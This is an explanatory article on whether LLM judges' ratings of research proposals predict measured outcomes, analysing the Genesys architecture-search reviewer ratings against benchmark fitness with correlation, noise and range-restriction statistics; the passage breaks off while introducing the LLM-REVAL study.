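# Do LLM judges' quality scores predict measured outcomes?

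## Judge scores and measured outcomes

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or compare pieces of work. Researchers first used LLM judges for text that has no single right answer, such as summaries and chatbot replies, because human graders are slow and expensive. Automated research systems, which generate ideas for experiments, designs for neural networks, or computer programs, now use LLM judges to grade each candidate before anyone builds or tests it. In these systems, the judge is often called a reviewer.

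The judge score is the number the judge gives a candidate, for example 4 out of 5. The measured outcome is what people observe after they have built the candidate or enough time has passed, such as a trained network's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), a program's running time, or the number of citations a paper collects. A system that picks candidates by judge score uses the score as a proxy, a measure that is easier to obtain and stands in for the one that matters. Anyone who has both numbers for the same candidates can check how good the proxy is.

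### How a judge grades a proposal

An LLM judge needs an item to grade and some criteria. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), the prompt may also include a reference answer, and it may present one item, a pair or a list. The judge returns a score, a ranking or a label, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a research system that searches for new language-model architectures. One LLM, the proposer, proposes a change to part of an existing design, and another, the reviewer, grades the proposal. The reviewer's prompt tells it to act as an expert in the field and includes the original design, the proposal, and other proposals based on the same design. The reviewer must search the literature before grading and give a low rating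 to a proposal that repeats one of the others.

The prompt then lists six criteria for the reviewer to assess before giving a single decimal score between 0 and 5: clarity, innovation, feasibility, scalability, accuracy and robustness, and efficiency. Each whole number from 1 to 5 has a description: 1 is a poor design with major issues, 3 a good design with room for refinement, and 5 an outstanding and highly innovative one. This rubric, meaning the criteria and described grades, doesn't set how much each criterion counts, so a 4.2 may reflect promising performance, an original idea, or simply a clear write-up. The prompt also includes instructions to expect no experimental results and to focus on whether the design is sound in theory.

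Cheng and colleagues set the pass mark at 4.0, and Genesys writes code only for proposals that reach it. Proposals that fall short go back to the proposer with the review, for up to five tries. The mark is high because the models tended to give encouraging ratings even when prompted to be strict.

In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), the judge is prompted to give ratings from 1 to 9 on five qualities, including novelty and feasibility, and a priority from 1 to 5. The project behind *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) used four reviewer prompts, all run on the same model, to shortlist ideas before any experiment. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, describes an "idea arena" in which the judge compares hypotheses in pairs instead of giving absolute scores, which is meant to keep its standards from drifting.

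Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, go furthest in turning grades into a decision rule. Their reviewer gives every idea three whole numbers from 0 to 100, for utility ($v_u$), quality ($v_q$) and exploration value ($v_e$), and the system runs the idea with the highest weighted sum:

$$w_u v_u + w_q v_q + \kappa v_e$$

The weights $w_u$ and $w_q$ reward ideas that look good. The weight $\kappa$ rewards ideas in territory the system has not yet explored.

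### Why research systems use one

The reason is the money and computing time each design takes. In Genesys, the proposal stage, including drafting, literature searches and review, averaged $6.09 per design, and a finished design with working code averaged $28.63. The design then has to be trained. Cheng and colleagues' middle estimate, out of three, is that one run for a model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, takes 8,778 seconds, or almost two and a half hours, on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). Their full plan of 1,590 runs, most of them on much smaller models, would take one such machine 16.6 days.

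Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) write in *AIM* that proposing an idea takes little effort, and that most of the effort goes into getting reliable evidence about it by building and testing it. According to Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, most research systems run every candidate idea, some use an LLM to choose which ideas get a full run, and others avoid LLM judgment because models often assess their own work unreliably.

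### Repeating, agreeing, predicting

People who say that a judge "works" can mean that it gives the same score twice, agrees with human graders, or gives scores that predict outcomes. Evidence for one of these properties is weak evidence for the others.

Reliability concerns repetition. It is the share of a measure's variation that is not noise and would reappear if one measured again. Writing variance for the average squared distance from the mean,

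$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{total variance} - \text{noise variance}}{\text{total variance}}$$

Suppose a judge's ratings of a set of proposals have a variance of 0.40, and its repeated ratings of the same proposal have a variance of 0.10. The reliability is (0.40 − 0.10)/0.40, or 0.75. If the same judge rates a set of more similar proposals, with a total variance of only 0.15, the reliability falls to (0.15 − 0.10)/0.15, or 0.33, although the judge is as noisy as before.

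A reliability figure describes both the judge and the answers being judged. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this with KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient for yes-or-no verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing only the mix of answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu also points out that running one prompt many times reveals only the randomness in the model's sampling. Testing whether the score depends on the wording of the instructions requires varying that wording.

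Researchers usually test LLM judges by checking whether they agree with people. Early studies mostly correlated the judges' scores with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues class this as convergent validity, in which a measure counts as valid because it correlates with another, already accepted measure of the same thing. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a later guide to good practice, observes that a typical evaluation still ends with a correlation against a chosen reference metric, which covers only one aspect of validity. For example, a judge of research proposals that matches experts perfectly still cannot predict which architecture will train well if the experts cannot.

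Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a later measured outcome. It requires some reliability, since pure noise predicts nothing, but a reliable score can still lack predictive validity. A judge that graded proposals by their length, for example, would be almost perfectly repeatable and probably useless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found a milder version of this problem in real judges. They edited texts in ways that should leave the verdict alone and in ways that should change it. Judges with high stability scored 0.945 on the first kind of edit but only 0.319 on responding to the second. The experiment shows that stable judges can respond poorly to changes that should alter their verdicts, but it does not measure predictive validity because it included no later outcomes.

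The terms used in the literature are not much help in telling what was measured. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, counts "judgment validity" as one component of reliability and measures it by accuracy and agreement with labels. It is safest to ignore the name given to a result and check which two sets of numbers were compared.

### Measuring the link

To measure predictive validity one takes candidates that have both a judge score $x$ and a measured outcome $y$, and computes how far the two move together. Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

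$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \; \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the means. The numerator is positive when candidates with above-average scores tend to have above-average outcomes. The denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Where a low outcome is good, as with running time or cost, a useful judge should have a negative $r$. Adding half a point to every rating leaves $r$ unchanged, so uniform leniency does not lower $r$. For the same reason, $r$ cannot be used to determine whether 4.0 is a sensible pass mark.

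Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, replaces each number with its place in the order and then computes $r$ on the places. When there are no ties this reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a candidate's two ranks and $n$ is the number of candidates.

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outcome that the best-fitting straight line accounts for. With $\hat{y}_i$ for the line's value at candidate $i$,

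$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

For a single score, $R^2$ is the square of its correlation $r$ with the outcome, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation. Squaring also removes the sign, so a judge that ranks everything backwards can have a high $R^2$. Bansal and colleagues preferred $R^2$ to a rank correlation for numerical predictions because ranks use only the order of the ideas, while $R^2$ also uses the predicted size of the differences between them. A grade out of 5 has no natural unit, so a rank correlation is often the more sensible starting point for grades.

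Take five invented designs. The mean rating is 4.2 and the mean benchmark score is 60.

| Design | Rating | Benchmark score (%) | Rating minus mean | Benchmark minus mean | Product | Rank by rating | Rank by benchmark | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 59 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 4.5 | 61 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4.2 | 64 | 0.0 | 4 | 0.0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
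| D | 4.0 | 60 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 3.5 | 56 | −0.7 | −4 | 2.8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The products add up to 2.5. The squared rating differences add up to 0.98 and the squared benchmark differences to 34, so

$$r = \frac{2.5}{\sqrt{0.98 \times 34}} = \frac{2.5}{5.77} \approx 0.43$$

and $R^2$ is about 0.19. The squared rank differences add up to 14, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 14}{5 \times 24} = 0.30$$

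Pearson's $r$ is higher than the rank correlation because design E is far below average on both measures. That distance raises $r$, but the rank correlation reflects only that E came last on both.

Five designs are too few to put much trust in either correlation. A judge that ranked the designs at random would get a rank correlation of 0.30 or more about a third of the time (41 of the 120 possible orders). Leaving out design E changes $r$ to −0.44 and $\rho$ to −0.40.

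Measured outcomes are also noisy, since the same design trained twice rarely gets the same score. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan research, re-ran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. It estimated that even an ideal forecaster would miss by about a fifth of the usual change in score from one experiment to the next.

### What a weak link costs

Suppose the budget in the example covers two training runs. The system picks A and B, which average 60, the same as the expected average for two designs picked at random. It discards C, the best of the five. In practice, the runs for A and B would be on record, but nobody would notice that C had been missed, because it would never have a benchmark score.

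In Genesys, the measured outcome is fitness, a design's average benchmark performance across tasks and model sizes. Cheng and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between rating and fitness among the designs that passed review.

The DeepScientist results are more favourable to judges. The system generated about 5,000 ideas, tested roughly 1,100, and found 21 that improved on the published methods it started from. Weng and colleagues estimate that testing every idea would have taken over 100,000 GPU hours, against the 20,000 they used. When they tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of the three tasks, the success rate was effectively zero, compared with 1 to 3% for ideas the system selected. This is real evidence that the selection helped, but it covers the whole selection rule, including a bonus for unexplored territory, and doesn't show whether higher-scored ideas did better among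 those tested. The random tests also don't rule out many missed successes. Even zero successes in 300 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 50 of the 5,000 ideas, which is more than twice as many as the system found.

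## The Genesys test: reviewer ratings against benchmark results

The Genesys experiment, which Cheng and colleagues first published in June 2025, produced about a thousand designs with both a reviewer's rating and a benchmark result. Genesys built and trained the designs that passed review, even narrowly, so their ratings can be compared with their benchmark results.

### From proposal to trained model

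A language model is a stack of repeated blocks, each made of units such as an attention layer or a normalisation step. Genesys searches for a better block, starting from five designed by people: GPT (the standard transformer), Mamba2, RetNet, RWKV6 and TTT. One of its designs, Geogate, is a transformer with a new attention unit meant to correct certain positional biases.

To produce a proposal like Geogate's, Genesys first picks a parent design, usually one that has already scored well at several model sizes. The proposer changes one unit of a single parent 75% of the time, combines units from two parents 20% of the time, and otherwise starts from scratch. The proposer can search academic databases, the web and a library of 297 papers on language-model architecture. The finished proposal must include mathematical or logical arguments for expecting an improvement, a design plan and pseudo-code.

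Genesys picks a reviewer model at random before each design session, and that model grades every draft of the proposal. After a rejection, the proposer searches further and rewrites, so the final rating may be for a fifth draft, revised to satisfy that particular reviewer. Some of the improvement will be in the design, but some may be only in the argument for it, and the rating doesn't separate the two.

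An approved proposal goes to three more LLMs. A planner chooses which unit to write next, a coder writes it, and an observer rates the code out of 5, with 3 as the pass mark. An ordinary program, the symbolic checker, also runs the code to test, for example, that the model can't access the text it is supposed to predict and that ten steps of training reduce the error. A unit must pass both the observer's review and the checker's tests.

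Cheng and colleagues measured what each part contributes by having Genesys write code for 100 approved proposals. The full system produced valid code for 92% of them. That fell to 89% without the observer, an LLM that grades the code, and to 30% without the symbolic checker, which runs it. The comparison favours the checker because "valid" means passing the checks, and the observer also assesses things the validity rate doesn't measure, such as whether the code is faithful to the proposal. Even so, the checker did far more than the observer to produce working designs.

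Genesys then trains the design from scratch and tests it on benchmarks. To save computing time, it uses what Cheng and colleagues call a Ladder of Scales, with many small runs at the bottom and a few large ones at the top. The plan allowed for 1,000 runs at 14 million parameters, 400 at 31 million, 150 at 70 million, 40 at 125 million and 5 at 350 million. Each run used between 0.7 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text on the lowest rung and 50 billion on the highest. Genesys chooses which designs move up mainly by their measured results, with some picked at random, and does not use the reviewer's rating.

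Language-model fees averaged $28.63 per design, but a few expensive designs raised that average well above the median of $16.90. The proposal stage accounted for 21% of the average, and its median cost was $2.68. Dropping the reviewer would save only part of the proposal stage's cost.

### The measured outcome

For a block $B$, $M$ benchmark tasks and $K$ model sizes, the formula for fitness is

$$\mathcal{F}(B) = \frac{1}{M \cdot K} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \text{Perf}(B, D_i, S_j)$$

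Here $\text{Perf}(B, D_i, S_j)$ is the score that a model of size $S_j$ built from block $B$ gets on task $D_i$. A design that scored 0.50 and 0.60 on two tasks at a small size, and 0.54 and 0.64 at a larger one, would have a fitness of 0.57.

Genesys produced 1,162 new designs, of which 1,062 completed training and testing. The other 100 (8.6%) failed at that stage, which can happen if training diverges, for example. Fitness averaged 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so most designs scored within a few percentage points of one another.

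Fitness is not a clean measure, for two reasons. First, the designs were not all tested at the same model sizes. With 1,000 runs planned at the smallest size and 400 at the next, most designs never got beyond 14 million parameters. Larger models usually score higher. The GPT design, for example, averaged 57.0% on nine tasks at 125 million parameters and 61.8% at 350 million, though the larger model also had twice as much training text. If a design's fitness is averaged over only the sizes it reached, as the budget more or less requires, part of the difference in fitness between designs that reached different sizes is due to size.

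Second, the formula can't be complete. Cheng and colleagues list the lowest, average and highest result on each of the 29 benchmarks used in the search. A design that equalled the highest result on every benchmark would average only about 0.39. To get a mean fitness of 0.61, they must have selected or rescaled the benchmarks in a way the formula doesn't show. This makes it hard to say exactly what the reviewer's ratings were supposed to predict, though it doesn't make the fitness number useless.

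### Ratings by reviewer model

Four models took turns as reviewer. They date from August to October 2024, so they are now two years old. The last column of the table below shows how many standard deviations separate each model's average rating from the pass mark of 4.0.

| Reviewer model | Chance of being drawn | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Mean relative to pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
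| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 4.23 | 4.20 | 0.11 | 2.1 above |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 4.22 | 4.20 | 0.13 | 1.7 above |
| o1-mini | 25% | 3.78 | 4.10 | 0.72 | 0.3 below |
| o1-preview | 25% | 3.64 | 4.00 | 0.72 | 0.5 below |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave nearly every proposal about the same rating. GPT-4o used only five different values in the whole experiment, and Claude never gave a rating as low as 3.0. A proposal failed only if it scored about two standard deviations below Claude's average. These two models reviewed roughly half of the design sessions, and few proposals can have failed in those sessions.

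The two o1 models spread their ratings far more widely and rejected some proposals. But the gate was less strict than "4 out of 5" suggests, because the proposer has five tries. The median rating from o1-preview was 4.00, so at least half of its ratings met the threshold. If each draft had an independent 50% chance of passing, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. Real drafts are not independent, since a hopeless idea may fail every time, but the proposer also gets advice after each failure, which should improve its chances.

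Mixing the reviewers causes a further problem for anyone who wants to use the ratings as a scale. A 4.1 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than one standard deviation below what that model usually gave. From o1-preview, the same 4.1 is comfortably above average. When the ratings are pooled, the two proposals look equally good. One remedy is to subtract each model's mean from its ratings and divide by its standard deviation before comparing them:

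$$z = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{model's mean}}{\text{model's standard deviation}}$$

The Claude rating then becomes −1.2 and the o1-preview rating 0.6. A simpler approach is to compute a separate correlation for each reviewer. Cheng and colleagues report a single coefficient for all four, so the average could hide a useful signal from one of the o1 models.

### Ratings against fitness

That coefficient is close to zero, but the paper is inconsistent about its sign. Cheng and colleagues describe the correlation between rating and fitness as low but negative, while the caption under the scatter plot gives it as 0.04, with no minus sign. The neighbouring caption also gives 0.04 for the correlation between design cost and fitness, which they describe as positive. The rating caption may be missing a minus sign, or someone may have copied the number from the cost caption, in which case the true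 value is a different number that Cheng and colleagues considered low.

If the size is right, the sign makes little practical difference. A correlation of 0.04 in either direction accounts for 0.16% of the variation in fitness. It can also be turned into a prediction. On the best-fitting line, a proposal rated one standard deviation above average has an expected fitness higher by

$$r \times \text{standard deviation of fitness} = 0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016$$

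which is less than a fifth of a percentage point.

The number of designs is large enough to rule out a strong relationship among those that passed. The standard error of a correlation near zero is roughly $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of designs. With about 1,060 designs, the standard error is 0.031, and a 95% interval extends about 0.06 on either side of the measured value. A measured 0.04 is compatible with true values from about −0.02 to 0.10, and a measured −0.04 with values from about −0.10 to 0.02. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because designs that share a parent are not independent. Even so, a true correlation of 0.3 in this group would very likely have been detected.

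For comparison, the amount spent on a design had almost no relation to how well it performed. Higher spending mostly meant more rounds of coding and debugging. If the expensive designs were more ambitious or harder to code, that had little visible effect on their fitness.

Cheng and colleagues report a third correlation of 0.14, but it is also unclear what this one measures. The text describes it as the correlation between a design's fitness and its place in the sequence of designs, showing that fitness slowly improved. The caption describes the same plot as proposal rating against time. Elsewhere in the paper, the average fitness of the evolving population rises by 7.1 percentage points over the first 1,000 designs. With a standard deviation of 4 points, a steady rise of that size should produce a correlation of around 0.5. The caption may therefore be right that the 0.14 describes ratings,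 which would have risen slightly during the run, unless the population averages leave out some of the weaker designs. If the text is right, a design's place in the sequence predicted its fitness better than the rating of a reviewer who had read the proposal and searched the literature.

### What the weak correlation leaves open

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the rating is imprecise and can't effectively show the quality of designs that passed review. They still see the reviewer as a filter for novelty and for forms of quality that benchmarks don't capture. They add that the low-rated proposals it excluded might have had lower fitness.

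The reviewers may have screened out weaker proposals, but Genesys never built the rejected ones, so the experiment has no evidence on this. A correlation computed only on approved designs also tends to come out too weak, an effect called range restriction. Even so, these results give no good reason to test the highest-rated approved proposals first when computing time is limited.

Cheng and colleagues ran several reduced versions of Genesys, but none removed the reviewer, even though removing it would be the obvious way to test whether the gate was worth having. The most informative version ignored benchmark results when selecting parents. Proposals still had to pass review, but designs that had done badly on the benchmarks were as likely to become parents as those that had done well. Over the first 300 designs, the population's average fitness rose by 2.2 percentage points, compared with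 4.1 in the full system. After 500 designs, the gains were 1.7 and 5.9 points, respectively.

The reduced version also had errors in training and testing with 27% of its designs, compared with just under 9% for the full system. Review did not make up for the missing results on either measure. The comparison shows that most of the improvement depended on information that Genesys could get only by training the designs. The reviewer may still have contributed, since both versions had one.

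### Predicting fitness from a list of parts

Another analysis by Cheng and colleagues suggests that the differences in fitness between these designs were not mostly luck, due to noisy benchmarks for instance. If they had been, any judge would have had a correlation near zero. Cheng and colleagues did not present this analysis as a test of the reviewer.

They described each design only by a list of its units' names. The list for the standard transformer, for example, includes multi-head attention, a gated feed-forward layer, a normalisation step and a position encoding. The lists leave out how the units connect and what the proposals claimed for them. They then divided fitness into four levels and trained a naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest machine-learning methods, to predict each design's level from its list.

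The classifier works by counting. From the training designs, it estimates how common each fitness level is, and how often each unit turns up in designs at that level. For a new design with units $u_1, \dots, u_m$, it multiplies these together,

$$P(\text{level} \mid u_1, \dots, u_m) \propto P(\text{level}) \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(u_k \mid \text{level})$$

and chooses the level with the highest product. The method is "naive" because it treats the units as if they occurred independently of one another within each level.

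Cheng and colleagues trained it on 848 designs and tested it on the remaining 212. It put 62% of the test designs at the right level. Since 116 of the 212 were at the lowest level, always guessing the lowest would have been right 55% of the time. The paper's recall figures (the share of designs at each level that the classifier identified) translate into these counts:

| Fitness | Test designs | Classified correctly |
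|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 116 | 101 |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 72 | 19 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 16 | 12 |
| Above 0.70 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 212 | 132 |

Overall, the classifier gave 16 more correct answers than the constant guess, a modest gain. Its result in the third row is more impressive. It placed 17 designs between 0.65 and 0.70, and 12 of them belonged there. Only 16 of the 212 test designs were in that range, so 17 random picks would have included one or two. But the classifier missed all eight of the best designs, which are the most important ones for a research system to find.

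The classifier was 78% accurate on the training designs, so some of what it learned did not carry over to new ones. But the result doesn't seem to depend on which designs were used for testing. Cheng and colleagues repeated the exercise with five different splits of the data and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of a level's designs that the classifier finds with the share of its picks that are right. The score averaged 0.66 on the held-out designs, with a spread of 0.02.

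Even among designs that had passed review, a classifier based on a crude count of components partly predicted fitness. It may have done so without learning what makes an architecture good. Genesys builds new designs out of old ones, and a few successful parents have a great many descendants. If relatives ended up in both the training and test sets, the classifier could do well by recognising a design's family. The median unit appears in only one design, so much of the classifier's information must come from the minority of units that many designs share. Recognising families would still help a system choose what to train next, but it would help less with a design from a new family.

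The comparison with the reviewer is also uneven because the classifier learned from the measured fitness of 848 designs, whereas the reviewer judged each proposal from its text, the literature and some related proposals. But any research system that has been running for a while has such results and can use them with little effort. Adding the reviewer's rating to the classifier's inputs would have shown whether the rating contained any information about fitness that the list of parts did not. Cheng and colleagues don't report trying this.

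## Why a correlation comes out weak or negative

A check like the one on Genesys can make a decent judge look useless if there are too few designs, the benchmarks are noisy, or the designs that were trained all had similar ratings. Most such problems make a real correlation look smaller than it is, and only a few can make it look negative. This difference matters for Genesys, where the correlation between rating and fitness was about 0.04, either positive or negative.

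To show the size of each effect, suppose a judge's ratings would correlate at 0.30 with the quality of the designs if someone trained every proposal and measured the results without error. That correlation is far from perfect, but the ratings would still contain some information about quality.

### Sampling error

A correlation measured on a sample of designs differs by chance from the true correlation across all possible designs. With the 1,062 designs in Genesys, the 95% margin of error is only about ±0.06. With 30 designs it would be ±0.38, and the hypothetical judge would have about a 5% chance of showing a negative correlation.

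The Genesys margin should be somewhat wider because many of the designs are related. When Cheng and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on the 1,454 entries in the system's family tree, it found 93 groups, the largest with 269 members. Relatives that resemble each other in both rating and fitness add less information than strangers would. For groups of equal size $m$, the squared margin grows by a factor of about

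$$1 + (m-1)\,c_x c_y$$

where $c_x$ and $c_y$ are the shares of the variation in ratings and in fitness that lie between groups. If those shares were 0.1 and 0.3 (both guesses) and every group had 16 members, the margin would rise from 0.06 to 0.07. Very uneven groups like these would raise it further.

Sampling error can push an estimate in either direction, so a weak positive correlation can come out negative. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a strongly negative correlation in a large sample.

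### Noise in the score and the outcome

Random error widens the spread of a measure without making it move any more closely with anything else. The correlation therefore shrinks, an effect called attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{reliability of score} \times \text{reliability of outcome}}$$

If half the variation in measured fitness is noise, the hypothetical judge's correlation falls from 0.30 to $0.30 \times \sqrt{0.5} = 0.21$. Even a perfect judge would only reach 0.71. The 0.30 already includes the effect of noise in the judge's ratings, so the calculation doesn't adjust for it again. Including that noise is right for a system that picks designs by a single rating, because the system has to use the noisy rating. A researcher who wanted to know how good the judge's underlying opinion was would correct for the rating noise as well.

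The benchmark results in Genesys give some idea of how noisy its outcome was. Cheng and colleagues chose nine tasks for the final comparison of designs, and the table shows how the models trained during the search did on them. The last column is the standard deviation that guessing would produce on a test with $n$ two-way questions, $\sqrt{0.25/n}$.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Random baseline (%) | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Standard deviation from guessing (points) |
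|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 408 | 31.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| WNLI | 71 | 43.7 | 50.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| BLiMP | 65,093 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| RTE | 277 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| WSC273 | 273 | 49.8 | 50.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Inverse scaling | 29,548 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| CoLA | 1,043 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 49.1 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 48.8 | 49.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

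On six of the nine tasks, the scores varied no more than they would have if every model had guessed. Cheng and colleagues had tried to select informative tasks, keeping those with more than 200 questions, a standard deviation above one point, and a best result that clearly beat the random baseline. They took a wide spread in scores as a sign that models could learn the task, but guessing also produces a wide spread on a short test. They exempted WNLI from the length rule partly because its scores varied so much, but with 71 questions, luck alone would produce exactly that much variation.

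MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, has the widest spread of scores of any task, but the spread may have little to do with skill. The random baseline scored 31.62%, and several of the larger trained models scored exactly 68.38%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if the baseline answered "no" to every question and the trained models always answered "yes". A design could gain about 37 points on this task just by changing its default answer.

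Results on different tasks were also weakly or negatively correlated. The highest correlation between any two of the nine tasks was 0.35, no other was above 0.25, and a few were below −0.5. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks test different abilities. That may be partly true, but scores that depended mostly on luck would produce much the same correlations.

A standard formula, which Zhu uses for checklists, turns the average correlation $\bar{r}$ between $K$ tasks into a reliability for their average:

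$$\frac{K\bar{r}}{1 + (K-1)\bar{r}}$$

Nine tasks with an average correlation of 0.1 between them would have a reliability of 0.5. The Genesys tasks probably correlated less than that. However, the formula treats a real strength on a single task as noise, and other results suggest a higher reliability. Cheng and colleagues trained ten designs, five of them created by people, at both 125 and 350 million parameters. The designs' nine-task averages at the two sizes correlate at about 0.68, although with only ten designs the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. But most designs in the search were never trained beyond 14 million parameters, and at such small sizes models do worse and luck affects their scores more. A reliability of 0.5 for fitness is therefore only a plausible guess.

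Attenuation can't change a correlation's sign, and correcting for it doesn't strengthen the evidence. *Artifacts and Bias in Effect Sizes*, a guide for researchers who combine studies, corrects for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the same square root. The ends of the confidence interval must also be divided by it, so an interval that included zero before the correction still includes it.

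### Range restriction

Genesys trained only the proposals that passed review. Suppose that fitness rises in a straight line with the rating, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. Removing the low-rated proposals leaves the line and the scatter as they were, but there is less variation in ratings to set against the scatter. If the passing ratings have a fraction $u$ of the full standard deviation, the correlation among them is

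$$r_{\text{passed}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Take the invented judge, whose correlation noise has already cut to 0.21, and let $u$ be a quarter. Then

$$r_{\text{passed}} = \frac{0.25 \times 0.212}{\sqrt{1 - 0.045 + 0.0028}} \approx 0.054$$

A quarter is a plausible assumption. All the Genesys ratings together had a standard deviation of 0.62, and a quarter of that is 0.16, a believable spread for ratings that must lie between 4.0 and 5.0.

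If noise and range restriction reduced a judge's true correlation from 0.30 to 0.054, a sample of 1,062 designs, with a margin of error of 0.06, would fail to show a statistically significant correlation more often than not. An observed correlation of 0.04 would be ordinary for that judge, but one as low as −0.04 would occur only about once in a thousand tries. The unclear sign of the coefficient in the Genesys paper therefore matters. Noise and range restriction could be hiding a useful judge if the coefficient is positive, but they are not enough to explain a negative one.

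They are not enough because $u$ and the square root are both positive, so the formula's result always has the same sign as $r$.

Under the same assumptions, if the observed correlation is 0.04, correcting for the restriction and then the noise raises it to about 0.22, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.53 that is consistent with either a useless judge or a very good one.

Range restriction can explain only part of the Genesys result. Proposals rated below the pass mark of 4.0 were never tested, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which reviewed about half the design sessions, rated nearly everything above it. If their ratings were roughly bell-shaped, cutting them off at 4.0 would leave more than 90% of the original spread and hardly change the correlation. The cutoff could therefore have hidden a strong relationship only where o1-mini or o1-preview was the reviewer.

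Range restriction can weaken a correlation considerably when selection is strict. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes a classic case from pilot training. Scores on a screening test had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the course, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula for range restriction predicts about 0.34, so range restriction accounts for roughly two-thirds of the drop. Some of the rest may be due to the pass-or-fail outcome, which varies little when almost everyone passes.

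Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, argue that researchers should routinely correct for range restriction, and cite an experiment in which the corrected figures were always closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones. They also quote critics, one of whom called range restriction a "red herring" in pilot selection because airlines never test an unselected population. Carretta and Ree reply that the right comparison group is the people who apply. For a research system, whether to correct depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to keep using a reviewer to screen proposals needs the correlation among all the proposals submitted, but someone deciding which approved design to train first needs the uncorrected figure, because only approved designs are left to choose from.

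### Selection that can reverse the sign

Carretta and Ree warn that selection can change a correlation's sign as well as its size. The sign can't change under the straight-line formula, so a change requires either a relationship that isn't a straight line or a kind of selection the formula doesn't cover.

Quality might rise with ratings up to 4.0 and then fall, if the highest ratings went to ambitious designs that were hard to train. The correlation would then be positive across all proposals but negative among those that passed the 4.0 cutoff.

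Selection may also depend on something besides the rating. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* illustrates this with 1,000 applicants who take two unrelated tests. The 20% with the highest combined scores get in. Someone with a poor score on one test can get in only with an excellent score on the other, so the two scores correlate at −0.71 among those admitted.

For selection on some third quantity $z$, which leaves a fraction $u_z$ of its standard deviation, the correlation between rating $x$ and outcome $y$ becomes

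$$\frac{r_{xy} - (1-u_z^2)\,r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{\left[1-(1-u_z^2)\,r_{xz}^2\right]\left[1-(1-u_z^2)\,r_{yz}^2\right]}}$$

The subtraction in the numerator can reverse the sign. In Genesys, 16% of design sessions ended without a tested model, mostly because of errors in training or testing. If those designs were the least robust, and robustness correlated at about 0.37 with both rating and fitness, excluding them would lower the correlation between rating and fitness by 0.05. That is possible, but only if the reviewers were fairly good at spotting robust designs, which would count in their favour.

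### Leaving out the middle

Selection can also make a judge look better than it is. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested an LLM reviewer on 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, before using it in a simulation of academic publishing. The reviewer was built on DeepSeek-R1, and each paper went through three reviews, a simulated author reply, a second round of reviews and a summary by a simulated area chair. The average score correlated at 0.50 with the human reviewers' scores. When an average of 6 or more counted as an acceptance, the reviewer matched the conference's decision 73.7% of the time.

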